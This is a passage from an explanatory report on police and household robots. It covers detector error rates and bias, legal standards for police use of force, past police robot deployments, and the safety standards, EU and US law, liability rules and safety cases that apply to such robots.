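The detector would need a specificity of 99.99% to get about one false alarm for each true one. By the zero-failure formula, testers could show this specificity with 95% confidence by screening about 30,000 unarmed people without a false alarm. The test is feasible, but they would have to screen real crowds, including people with umbrellas, power tools and artificial limbs.

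Having an operator check every alarm prevents many wrongful stops, but at 30 seconds each, the alarms from a million passers-by would take about 417 hours to check, or more than four hours for each weapon found. An operator who sees hundreds of false alarms in a row may also start dismissing every alarm.

The result is very different when police already have reason to suspect a weapon. If half the people a robot approaches after emergency calls are armed, only 5% of its alarms are false. The same detector could help at a siege but be useless on patrol. Even a correct alarm shows only that someone has a weapon, not that they threaten anyone. *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (Asaro, 2016), a draft paper on robots and police use of force, mentions Sikhs who carry religious knives and Americans who carry guns openly where the law allows it.

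By the same arithmetic, a maker's claim of "accuracy above 95%", such as SUPCON's for its traffic robots, is not enough to work out what share of warnings are wrongful. Suppose the software correctly classifies 95% of riders with helmets and 95% of riders without. If half of 1,000 riders have no helmet, it gives 475 correct warnings and 25 wrongful ones, so 5% of warnings are wrongful. If only 20 of the 1,000 have no helmet, it gives 19 correct warnings and 49 wrongful ones, so 72% are wrongful. If "accuracy" instead means the share of violations that the robot detects, the figure doesn't measure wrongful warnings.

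Police could cheaply estimate the real share of wrong warnings by having people check a random sample against video. If 50 of 1,000 sampled warnings were wrong, the real share would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%.

### When errors fall on some groups more than others

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified people in photographs as male or female. Their error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many face-matching programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others, although some of the most accurate programs showed hardly any difference.

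Both results are old, and they concern faces, not weapons or gestures. Makers of police robots do not appear to have published comparable figures for their detectors. The tests are good evidence that a detector's error rates can differ greatly between groups, but they can't be used to estimate the differences for a particular robot. As with injuries, a police force would have to measure false alarms separately for each group.

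Where police send the robots also matters. If a detector's false-alarm rate is 5% for one group and 10% for another, and robots patrol the second group's streets twice as often, people there get four times as many false alarms for the same behaviour. Isaacs and colleagues note that two early deployments of New York's robot dog were in a Bronx neighbourhood and a Manhattan housing project. They also warn that a robot that predicts traffic violations from past enforcement data may just return to where officers used to look. Asaro adds that the extra arrests there could then be used to justify more robots.

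Robots could also reduce unequal treatment. Human officers choose which speeding drivers to stop, and Isaacs and colleagues cite evidence that these choices fall disproportionately on Black Americans. A robot could, in theory, stop every driver who breaks a given rule, or none of them. That would remove the officer's discretion about whom to stop, but treatment could still be unequal because of which streets are chosen and because the detector makes more errors for some groups than for others.

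### The legal tests for force

The main international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement* (1990), which a UN congress adopted in Havana. It is not a treaty, although Asaro treats it as a statement of customary international law. Its requirements fall under four tests:

- Necessity: officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use force only if those means fail or have no prospect of working.
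- Proportionality: they must use restraint and match the force to the seriousness of the offence and to their legitimate aim.
- Precaution: police must prepare in ways that reduce harm, for example by evaluating less-lethal weapons carefully, training officers to negotiate and getting medical help to the injured quickly.
- Accountability: officers must report injuries and deaths, an independent authority must be able to review them, and victims must have access to a judicial process. Commanders are responsible if they knew or should have known of unlawful force and did not do all they could to stop it.

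Firearms have stricter limits. Officers may use them mainly against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a grave threat to life, and only when milder means are insufficient. They must normally give a clear warning and time to respond. Intentional killing is lawful only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police force to be "reasonable". In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges should take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene and allow for split-second decisions. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), it held that police may not use deadly force against a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. According to an ACLU analysis, it generally makes no legal difference whether police kill with a robot, a gun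 or a fist.

Asaro argues that American rules fall short of the UN standard, partly because some of them permit force merely to make a person obey a lawful order. A robot could therefore follow its local rules and still violate international standards. Asaro concludes that an engineer who built the American rules into a robot would be acting irresponsibly.

The American test also fits robots badly because it assumes that an officer is in danger. Suppose a man with a knife stands alone in a locked car park, ten metres from a police robot. If he ran at an officer, she might reasonably fear for her life, but the robot risks only damage. It can back away and wait for hours, so it does not need to use force. But if a bystander walks in and the man runs towards her at 5 m/s, she may be in danger within two seconds. A robot with the power to use force would have to recognise that change and choose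 the mildest response that could still protect her.

### What a machine would have to judge

To apply these tests by itself, a robot would have to judge a person's intent. Asaro recalls the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King in 1991. Defence experts went through the video frame by frame and argued that a movement of King's ankle, as he lay face down while being beaten, showed that he meant to get up and fight. Another viewer might see only a reaction to pain. A robot's designer would have to choose between such interpretations. If engineers trained the robot on officers' past decisions, they would probably teach it to interpret movements as the officers did.

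Surrender is easier to recognise when people signal it in the standard way. Asaro's published article, *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), accepts that engineers might build a system that recognises raised hands. But someone with an injured shoulder can't raise both arms, and someone who is deaf may not know that police have ordered them to. In his draft, Asaro mentions a deaf man whom police shot for failing to follow spoken orders, after he had tried to tell them that he couldn't hear.

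To judge whether a threat is imminent, the robot must predict what will happen if it does nothing. It must also tell a real gun from a toy. American law requires toy guns to have an orange tip, but people can remove it, and Asaro doubts that a neural network would tell them apart better than a person does. Context helps, since a gun in a shop's toy section is probably a toy, but police have shot people even there.

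A person in a mental health crisis can seem defiant or threatening when they are only frightened or confused. A seizure or panic attack can look similar. According to Asaro, police have shot several people even after learning of their mental condition. A diagnosis in a database would therefore not be enough to protect someone from a robot. The robot would also have to change its behaviour in response to the diagnosis.

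Engineers could stage encounters with actors and count the robot's mistakes. If it recognised surrender in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A robot with a gun and that failure rate could shoot one in every hundred people who surrender. The actors would also have to resemble real people in crisis, which is hard to verify. When the robot judges someone's intent, there is often no agreed right answer to compare its judgement with. If it uses force and the encounter ends peacefully, that doesn't show the force was needed.

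### What police have done with remote-controlled robots

The American cases all involve robots under human control. In July 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. They attached about a pound of C4 explosive to the robot and drove it to him by remote control, in what was apparently the first deliberate killing by police robot in the United States (Joh 2016, *Policing Police Robots*). The Policing Project reports in *Force* that American police have not killed anyone with a robot since.

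Police in Dallas chose the target and the moment, and the robot only carried the explosive, so the case is no evidence that a machine can make such decisions. Whether the killing was necessary depended on facts that outsiders did not have at first, such as whether the gunman could still reach anyone. No special rule covered the use of robots. Seven years later, Isaacs and colleagues still found little regulation of police ground robots.

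A police department's announcement that it will not arm robots is easier to reverse than a law. In October 2022, police in Oakland, California, considered robots armed with shotguns. A day after The Intercept reported on the idea, the department announced that it would not arm robots, according to The Western Journal's *Police Robots Authorized to Kill?*

San Francisco's supervisors went further on 29 November 2022, when they voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police use robots for deadly force, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). Police could send a robot with an explosive charge to break into a building or to incapacitate or disorient a dangerous person. One of three senior officers had to authorise it, and the department said it had no plans to fit robots with firearms.

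As Marketplace quotes it, the policy allowed deadly force when the risk to life was imminent and "outweighs any other force option available". This test is unclear because it compares a risk with an option. Under the UN standard, the test is whether milder means would be sufficient.

After protests, the supervisors reversed their decision the following week. The Robot Report describes a unanimous vote to temporarily ban police from using robots for lethal force and to send the issue back to a committee. Police could still use the robots for bomb disposal and similar work.

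New York's current policy is much narrower. The NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), updated on 4 February, covers three models, including Digidog, a 70-pound (32 kg) robot dog. Trained operators may use them for tasks such as searching for missing people or evidence and approaching hostage-takers, barricaded suspects and hazardous materials. Operators must stay at the scene and control the robot manually throughout.

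The policy prohibits weapons, surveillance, routine patrol with officers, traffic enforcement, crowd control, facial recognition, and immobilising a vehicle or suspect. In terms of the seven powers, officers can use the robots to talk to people and to observe an emergency, but not to detain anyone or use force.

These restrictions take most of the hard judgements away from the machine, but the department wrote them itself and can describe additional uses in an addendum. It also keeps only a log of deployments, with no video, sound or sensor data from the robots. This protects privacy, but if a robot dog fell on someone on a staircase, investigators would have no recording from the robot. According to the policy, misuse can cause severe injury or death, and sudden falls are rare, though it gives no number. Isaacs and colleagues suggest recording whole deployments and deleting the data after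 a fixed period unless an investigation needs it.

### Two proposals for regulation

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on all use of force by robots, lethal or less-lethal. Police could not use a robot to threaten someone, intentionally touch them without consent, or obstruct their movement. Exceptions would allow a robot to touch or obstruct people during search and rescue, for their own safety, or to keep them away from a hazard. The rules would require independent testing of physical safety, and makers would have to supply data to support their claims. Human operators would decide where a robot patrols and how it interacts with people, although the robot could steer around obstacles by itself.

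*Regulating Police Robots* examines how far existing police law should apply to robots. Isaacs and colleagues distinguish rules that constrain officers, such as warrant requirements, from rules that give them powers. The constraints should usually carry over, because an unjustified search harms a person just as much when a robot does it. For powers, they ask whether society wants a robot to do the job at all, and whether a robot needs the same freedom as an officer. For example, American police may pat down a suspect to protect themselves from hidden weapons. A remote-controlled robot doesn't need that protection, so the power should not carry over automatically.

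The paper rejects autonomous weapons in policing outright and sees a strong case against arming police robots at all. If a city does allow remote-controlled force, the paper recommends stricter standards than those for officers. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use, and an independent public review would follow every use. Lawmakers might also permit robots to use force only as a less harmful substitute for lethal force. Engineers could assess how often the lock fails, as they do for other safety functions, but not how often supervisors wrongly approve the weapon's use.

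The two proposals are not independent, because Governing, a magazine on state and local government, identifies the Policing Project's advisers as Isaacs's team. It also reports that the team does not rule out armed robots forever, but wants far more research first. By contrast, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a ban, arguing that police sometimes need remote-controlled robots for less-lethal force.

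### Would robots reduce the use of force?

The best argument for armed robots is that an operator at a safe distance has no reason to shoot in self-defence. A post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva argues that this removes the pressure to shoot first and should calm a confrontation. A robot can also get close enough to a person with a gun to use a Taser, which delivers an electric shock, when an officer would have to stay too far away to use one. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes a 2014 case in Albuquerque in which a police robot released chemical munitions in the motel room of a man with a gun, and he surrendered. In 2016, according to Isaacs and colleagues, Los Angeles County deputies used a robot to disarm a barricaded man.

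But these are selected successes, and they don't show how the sieges would have ended without a robot. Police might have waited longer or talked more. In the Los Angeles case, the robot took the gun away instead of using a weapon, so that case supports sending in unarmed robots at least as much as armed ones.

In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, Asaro argues against armed robots by pointing out that a robot has no right to self-defence and asking why it would then be justified in killing. The argument is convincing when only the robot is in danger, but it doesn't cover a gunman who is about to kill a hostage, since the law also permits force in defence of others.

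Critics also expect police to use force more often once it is easy and safe for them. Asaro cites SWAT teams, the heavily armed American police units. Police forces created them for bank robberies and armed riots, but now mostly use them to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. He fears that police could similarly use a rare hostage rescue by robot to justify using robots routinely. A person on a screen may also seem less human to the operator. When several people watch the same video and share the decision, each may feel less responsible, although Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that a group might also decide more calmly.

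A less-lethal weapon can make this problem worse. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned that police may rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to check whether the force is excessive (Common Dreams, 2014). Weapons with that label, including rubber bullets and tear gas, have killed people.

Automation would also remove officers who could refuse unlawful orders. The UN principles protect officers who refuse an unlawful order to use force, and officers who knowingly follow a manifestly unlawful order cannot use obedience as a defence if they had a reasonable chance to refuse. An autonomous robot has no conscience and no career to lose, and it refuses an order only if its engineers have programmed it to and it recognises the situation correctly.

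Heyns also asked who is responsible when a police robot causes harm. The maker may blame the operator, and the operator may blame the software. In American law, qualified immunity also protects officers from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case in which police released a dog on a man who was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier ruling had protected a suspect who was lying down, but the court did not consider the two situations similar enough for the right to be clearly established. Cases involving a new kind of robot could differ from earlier ones in many such ways. Isaacs and colleagues therefore propose a compensation scheme outside the courts.

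### Which disputes evidence could settle

To test whether operators are quicker to use force through a screen, researchers could randomly assign officers to handle the same staged encounters in person or by remote control, then compare how often and how severely each group used force. The moratorium would not prevent this research, because it would not require arming a robot on the street. The results would be weaker evidence about real sieges, where operators know that lives are at stake.

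Records from real deployments would have to include how often police use force as well as the injuries each time. Suppose police use force 100 times a year and seriously injure 20 people. If robots halved the injury rate but police then used force 300 times a year, they would seriously injure 30 people. A study that measured only injuries per use of force would show an improvement, even though ten more people were seriously injured each year.

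Tests could settle whether a weapon detector makes more errors for one group than another, but not how many innocent people police should be allowed to stop to find one weapon. Some people would accept ten brief stops for each gun found, and others would accept none, even if they agreed on every error rate. Similarly, good logs can show whether an operator or a software fault caused an injury, but legislators have to decide who pays.

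The deepest objection to letting robots use force autonomously is moral and does not depend on error rates. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) argues that even if autonomous weapons protected life better than human soldiers do, the rights to life and dignity would still rule out full autonomy in the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2021) applies a similar principle to policing. It says machines must not select and attack people without meaningful human control, and calls this "a moral line". Asaro considers it a fundamental moral question whether machines should ever be permitted to use such force, and urges researchers to stop designing robots that do.

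Someone who cares mainly about the number of wrongful deaths can reply that a person shot by mistake is dead whether an officer or a robot fired, and that banning a better machine would lead to more deaths. More accurate robots would strengthen that reply but would not answer Heyns, who objects to a machine making the decision, however rarely it is wrong. The disagreement has had little practical effect on autonomous police robots so far, because even those who would accept a machine that judges better than an officer have no method of showing that they have built one.

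## What current standards and laws require

Legislators and police forces are still deciding which powers a robot may hold. Rules on the physical safety of robots are older and more detailed, but many of them are voluntary technical standards. Laws are binding, but they usually state broad duties and leave the detail to standards. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that voluntary standards still matter because a company has to comply once a customer or a regulator demands certification.

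### Which standard covers which robot

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots outside factories. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. It warns that no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in collisions existed at the time.

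A draft of the revised ISO 13482, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), widens the scope to service robots in personal and professional use. It no longer covers robots that carry people, and it adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and riding in lifts. ISO (2025) registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025, but in mid-2026 it still listed the 2014 edition as the published one. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. A buyer who sees that number on a certificate should check that the edition has been published.

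The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is writing a separate standard, IEC 63682, for household robots used indoors. By May 2026 it was a committee draft for vote, and VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) invited German comments until 15 July. The original proposal, BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, excluded robots covered by ISO 13482, so a home humanoid may fall under only one of the two standards.

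A committee is drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that fall over without power. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, which she calls a fast schedule. Another project, ISO 25874, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots.

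| Standard | Robot and place | Latest recorded status in 2026 | What it demands of learned software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, including in homes | Published; under revision | Wrong decisions must not create an unacceptable risk |
| ISO 13482, revised | Service robots in homes and businesses | Final draft, awaiting approval | The 2024 draft has a clause on autonomous decisions, including how to verify them |
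| IEC 63682 | Household robots, indoors | Committee draft for vote | Nothing yet; its published scope doesn't mention learning |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots, in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft | Nothing yet; its scope concerns balance, not learning |
| ISO 25874 | Industrial and service robots in general | Working draft | Nothing yet; its scope doesn't mention learning |

A two-legged home robot such as NEO has no standard written for its main hazard, loss of balance. The revised ISO 13482 has clauses on instability while travelling, while carrying loads and in a collision, but ISO 25785-1, which deals specifically with active balance, covers only industrial robots. NEO may also be too fast for ISO 13482. Both versions exclude robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and NEO's advertised top speed is 6.2 m/s, or 22.3 km/h. 1X would have to cap the speed to bring the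 robot clearly within the standard.

### What is left for a police robot

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 does not apply to "military or public force application robots", and the 2024 draft keeps the exclusion in the same words. The public summary of the final draft, in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, lists only industrial and medical uses as out of scope. Because the summary is so short, its omission of military and public force robots is weak evidence that the committee has removed the exclusion.

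"Public force" probably means the police and similar services, as *force publique* does in French. The standard would then exclude any robot working for these services, whether or not it uses force. It would exclude the Hangzhou traffic robot, for example, even though that robot has no weapon and no power of arrest. The draft also has no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic, and the Hangzhou robots stand at road junctions.

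The general machinery standards apply whatever the robot is for. A police robot's maker can use ISO 12100 to assess hazards, ISO 13849-1 to set the reliability of the stop and IEC 60204-1 for the electrical equipment. A note in the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which GlobalSpec reproduces, says that the standard's safety principles can be useful for the robots it excludes. The 2024 draft also covers a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope, so it might cover a humanoid sold for both reception desks and police patrols.

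ISO 25874 could eventually fill part of the gap. Its listing, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), excludes defence and military uses but does not mention public force, and it leaves service robots to ISO 13482 only where that standard covers them. ISO 25874 was a working draft in April 2026, and the committee could later exclude public force too.

For now, the most practical tool is the purchase contract. A police force can require the maker to meet ISO 13482 as if it applied, have an outside laboratory test the robot, and report every injury. But the force decides how safe its robot must be, and bystanders have no part in the contract.

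### How the standards treat learned decisions

Under ISO 13482, a maker can reduce the risk of a wrong decision by making the decision more reliable or by limiting its consequences. For a robot that carries drinks, this might mean improving how it detects children or putting a lid on the cup. The standard has no test for how often a learned policy will choose badly in an unfamiliar home. The 2024 draft ties its safety functions to the performance levels described earlier, which suit scanners and brakes much better than neural networks.

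ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, gives guidance rather than requirements. It classifies AI in two ways, the first of which is by technology. In Class I, engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards to the software. In Class II, they can't apply those standards fully, but they can identify other methods that would provide the needed assurance. In Class III, they know of no sufficient set of methods.

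The second classification describes how the AI relates to the safety function. At level A, the AI is part of the safety function, as when a neural network detects a child and triggers a stop. At level B, engineers use it only while developing the safety function. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, it is separated well enough to have no effect.

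A learned policy that steers a wheeled robot is at level C if a separate scanner and brake stop the robot. A reckless policy would make the scanner and brake act more often, and each action is another chance for them to fail. If the same policy also has to keep a two-legged robot standing during an emergency stop, it is at level A, where the evidence has to be strongest. The report therefore gives makers a good reason to keep learned software out of safety functions, but it provides no method for approving a large network that has to be in one. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn the guidance into requirements.

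### Lee's criticism of the revised standard

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the revision of ISO 13482 neglects how people and robots change each other's behaviour. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he acknowledges that the standard and related guidance cover hazards such as unpredictability and wrong autonomous decisions, but he objects that they include no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from the relationship between person and robot.

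Suppose an elderly man gets used to a robot standing beside his armchair and starts leaning on it to get up. One evening, just as he reaches for the robot, it leaves to fetch the laundry, and he falls. The robot has stayed within all limits on speed, force and distance. A test on the day of delivery would not have found the hazard, because the man had not yet started leaning on the robot.

The complaint about enforcement is partly misplaced, since legislators and customers have to enforce standards and ISO has no power to. The complaint about test methods is stronger. The 2024 draft requires verification of autonomous decisions, which partly answers it, but the evaluation methods in its annexes concern braking distance and boarding a lift. A committee could require makers to observe a sample of households for several weeks and record how people start to use, tease or rely on the robot. That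 would be slow, and the result would depend on which households took part.

Lee raises the same problem, asking whose way of walking sets the baseline and who decides what counts as normal behaviour. He points out that the working groups do not systematically include older people, who are often the intended users. The contact limits have the same flaw, because they are based on a pain study of healthy adults.

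### Machinery law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. A machine must meet the regulation's essential health and safety requirements before it goes on sale. For most machines, the maker checks this itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. A machine that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the European Commission has published for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

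The Regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products, to examine any safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. When such a system is built into a machine, the notified body must examine that system but not the rest of the machine. If a home robot's arms follow a learned policy while an ordinary scanner and brake protect people, its maker might need no outside examination. A maker that uses a neural network to detect people and trigger the stop would probably need one. In a legged robot, the learned balancing software may itself be part of the stop, as in the Siemens study, which found no basis for certifying that software.

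The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". If the term means only software that continues to learn after sale, a network whose parameters stay fixed between updates would not be covered. If it includes any trained network, the rule covers nearly every modern detector. An official guide is in preparation, with a group working on AI, but it will not be binding, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), so a court may have to decide what the term means.

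The same draft minutes describe a review of about 670 existing standards. Where a standard doesn't cover a new requirement, such as one on AI safety, the Commission will restrict the standard's presumption of conformity. Certificates issued under the old law remain valid until their expiry dates, but a machine affected by the new AI requirements will need a supplementary certificate.

Self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". The maker must enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The limit on tasks and movement suits a robot that carries laundry between two rooms. It is harder to apply to NEO, since 1X claims the robot can attempt tasks with objects it has never encountered. A definition broad enough to include those tasks would give the maker far more to prove.

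The Machinery Regulation, the main EU law on machine safety, may not cover some robots. It excludes machines specially designed for police purposes, so a purpose-built patrol robot can fall outside both the Regulation and ISO 13482. The Regulation would still cover an ordinary commercial robot bought by a police force. It also excludes household appliances that come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a home robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. ISO's draft has an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation, while IEC 63682 belongs to a family of appliance standards. A maker could therefore argue that a humanoid that folds towels is an appliance, though other EU product-safety law would still apply.

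The Commission may also lack the evidence to correct such gaps. It is studying accidents to see which machines pose a high risk, but according to the minutes, its data concern mainly workplaces. The researchers tried to add the European Injury Database, which includes accidents outside work, but found its structure incompatible, so the study would probably miss a child hurt by a robot at home.

### The EU's AI Act

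The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for makers of "high-risk" AI systems. They must manage risks throughout each system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical records, enable logging and human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) reports that humanoids are widely expected to count as high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. That seems too broad, because Annex III lists uses, such as hiring, rather than types of robot, and making beds at home is not a listed use. Under the 2024 text, a bed-making robot is high-risk only if its AI is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the product law requires an outside assessment. The uncertainty over "self-evolving" therefore carries over into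 the AI Act. An amending law, known as the omnibus, has since changed the Act, so makers need to check how the amended text treats machinery.

The Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a serious imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. It classes several other police uses as high-risk, including judging the reliability of evidence. Detecting a missing helmet without identifying the rider doesn't clearly belong in any of these categories, so the Act's police rules might place few requirements on a European version of the Hangzhou robot.

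The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the omnibus took effect on 27 July and set new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A home robot sold in 2027 could therefore be in use for more than a year before any high-risk duty applied to robots of its kind.

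### Product safety law in the United States

General consumer law applies to home humanoids in the United States. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a maker that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. The Commission can then seek a recall. Mondaq reports that no coherent American framework governs home humanoids, which is a fair description of the rules written specifically for robots.

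The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve ordinary consumer products before sale, and it has no mandatory standard for humanoids. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires it to rely on a voluntary standard instead of a mandatory one if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and most makers would probably comply. Makers can seek certification to UL 3300, a North American standard for service and consumer robots, but no federal law requires them to. A robot made for police departments is generally not a consumer product, so even the 24-hour rule for reporting hazards may not apply to it.

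State law is more specific about data than about injury. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric data such as face geometry, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and there are about 20 different state privacy regimes, according to Mondaq. A home robot scans the faces of guests as well as owners, so its maker has to work out how to get guests' consent too. These privacy laws do not limit how hard a robot may hit a person.

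### Who pays after an injury

An injured American can usually sue on three grounds: the design was unreasonably dangerous, the individual robot had a manufacturing fault, or the maker failed to warn of a danger. A Mondaq article describes failure to warn as the most immediately usable, for example if the maker did not warn that the robot can't reliably tell a child from an adult. It describes design claims as difficult because a learning robot changes after purchase. This is a problem for a robot that learns continuously in the home. But if the maker changes the parameters only through updates, the design is the version that was running when the injury happened, and the main task is to obtain that version and the robot's logs.

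The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for an injured person to claim compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and holds the manufacturer liable for defects caused by its own updates. A court must consider how the robot's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. The injured person need not prove negligence, but must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

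If the family of a scalded toddler presents a plausible claim, a court can order the robot's maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume that the robot was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A disclosure rule like this would have helped the family of the girl kicked in Xiangyang, who say nobody has shown them the robot's logs. The Directive doesn't exclude police robots, so a pedestrian could use it against the maker of a patrol robot that the Machinery Regulation doesn't cover.

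A successful claim may go unpaid if no insurance covers it. According to Mondaq, a homeowner's policy may cover a visitor's injury but not a claim that the robot recorded them, and most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. The maker's policy may not have been written for a product that keeps changing after sale.

### China's standard system and proposed ethical standard

On 28 February 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. According to Robot Today, its six parts cover common terms, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, safety and ethics, and applications. More than 120 institutions and companies contributed, including Unitree. Robot Today calls it the first complete framework of its kind. In Chinese practice, a standard system is a plan for a family of standards, so finished safety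 tests may not yet exist for every part.

It also grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5. A high grade could help a buyer compare abilities, but it should not reassure anyone about safety, because a more capable robot can do more things that could cause harm, such as reaching the stove, lifting a pan or opening the medicine cupboard.

Later in 2026, the ministry announced a public consultation on a mandatory ethical standard for humanoids, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026). The standard would prohibit robots from encouraging emotional dependence and require that users be able to switch off emotional interaction with a single touch. Users would have to agree in advance to any intimate physical contact. It would also require informed consent to data collection, encrypted storage of biometric data and a tamper-resistant identification number.

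That number could help investigators trace a robot after an injury. The draft also assigns responsibilities to developers, makers and operators, but its reported contents include no limit on contact force and no test for falls. Chinese factories made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so a mandatory rule on contact force or falls could protect many more people than a voluntary one.

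### What a certificate establishes

A safety certificate is evidence that a named organisation examined a particular model against a particular edition of a standard and found that it met the requirements the examination covered. This evidence is valuable for a brake or a battery, because the next unit made should behave in nearly the same way. A CE mark alone is weaker evidence, since it often rests on the maker's own declaration.

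A certificate can cover much less than a robot's advertising suggests. For example, a certificate for the emergency-stop button does not cover the robot's decision to put a hot mug near a toddler. A good result under IEC 62849, a published set of tests for household robots, does not cover that decision either, because the tests measure performance rather than safety. IEC (2025) revised them to include obstacle avoidance and crossing thresholds.

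A robot's safety also depends on where it is used. Robot Today explains that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the industrial standard, no longer treats a robot as "collaborative" in itself and instead covers the whole application, because a robot that is safe for one task may be dangerous in another. The company that installs a factory robot assesses the task and the workspace, but usually nobody checks for stairs or young children when an owner sets up a robot at home.

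Software updates can also make a certificate out of date. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that the maker planned and documented in the original assessment. This exception could work for a small adjustment within tested limits, but it would be hard to justify for an update that adds a new task, such as cooking.

The maker of a certified robot can still be liable for injuries it causes. Under the EU directive, compliance excuses the maker only if following a legal requirement caused the defect. In the United States, complying with a federal consumer safety rule does not by itself protect a maker from a state injury claim, and certification to a voluntary standard is usually just one piece of evidence for the jury.

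## Writing the safety case and keeping it valid after release

A safety case explains why a robot is safe enough for the place where it will be used, such as somebody's living room. A certificate for the robot's scanner, a proof about its speed filter and hundreds of trials without an injury don't explain this by themselves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence consists of trustworthy facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The top claim is usually too broad to test, so engineers divide it into sub-claims narrow enough for particular evidence to support.

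### A fragment for a robot that carries drinks

In this invented example, a 30 kg two-legged robot brings drinks from the kitchen to the sofa. Its maker's top claim might be that, with software version 4.2 in single-storey homes, the robot causes less than one serious injury per million hours with people nearby. The limit must hold separately for adults, children and frail people. The maker divides it among three branches of the safety case.

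| | Contact | Falls | Scalds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim: serious injuries per million hours | At most 0.2 from blows or pressure | At most 0.5 from the robot falling on someone | At most 0.3 from drinks it carries |
| Protection | Gears that limit walking to 0.8 m/s; padding that squashes by 3 cm; arms too weak to press with more than 140 N | Learned software that keeps the robot balanced | A cup whose lid has a heat-sensitive latch that stays shut above 50 °C |
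| Evidence | Contact formula; force measurements on a dummy | Pushes and slips in simulation and on the real robot | Drop tests with full cups; repeated tests of the latch |
| Main assumption | Limits based on adult volunteers also protect children and frail people | Simulated floors and shoves resemble real ones | The robot carries hot drinks only in this cup |
| What the branch rests on | Independent barrier | Learned policy | Independent barrier, if the assumption holds |

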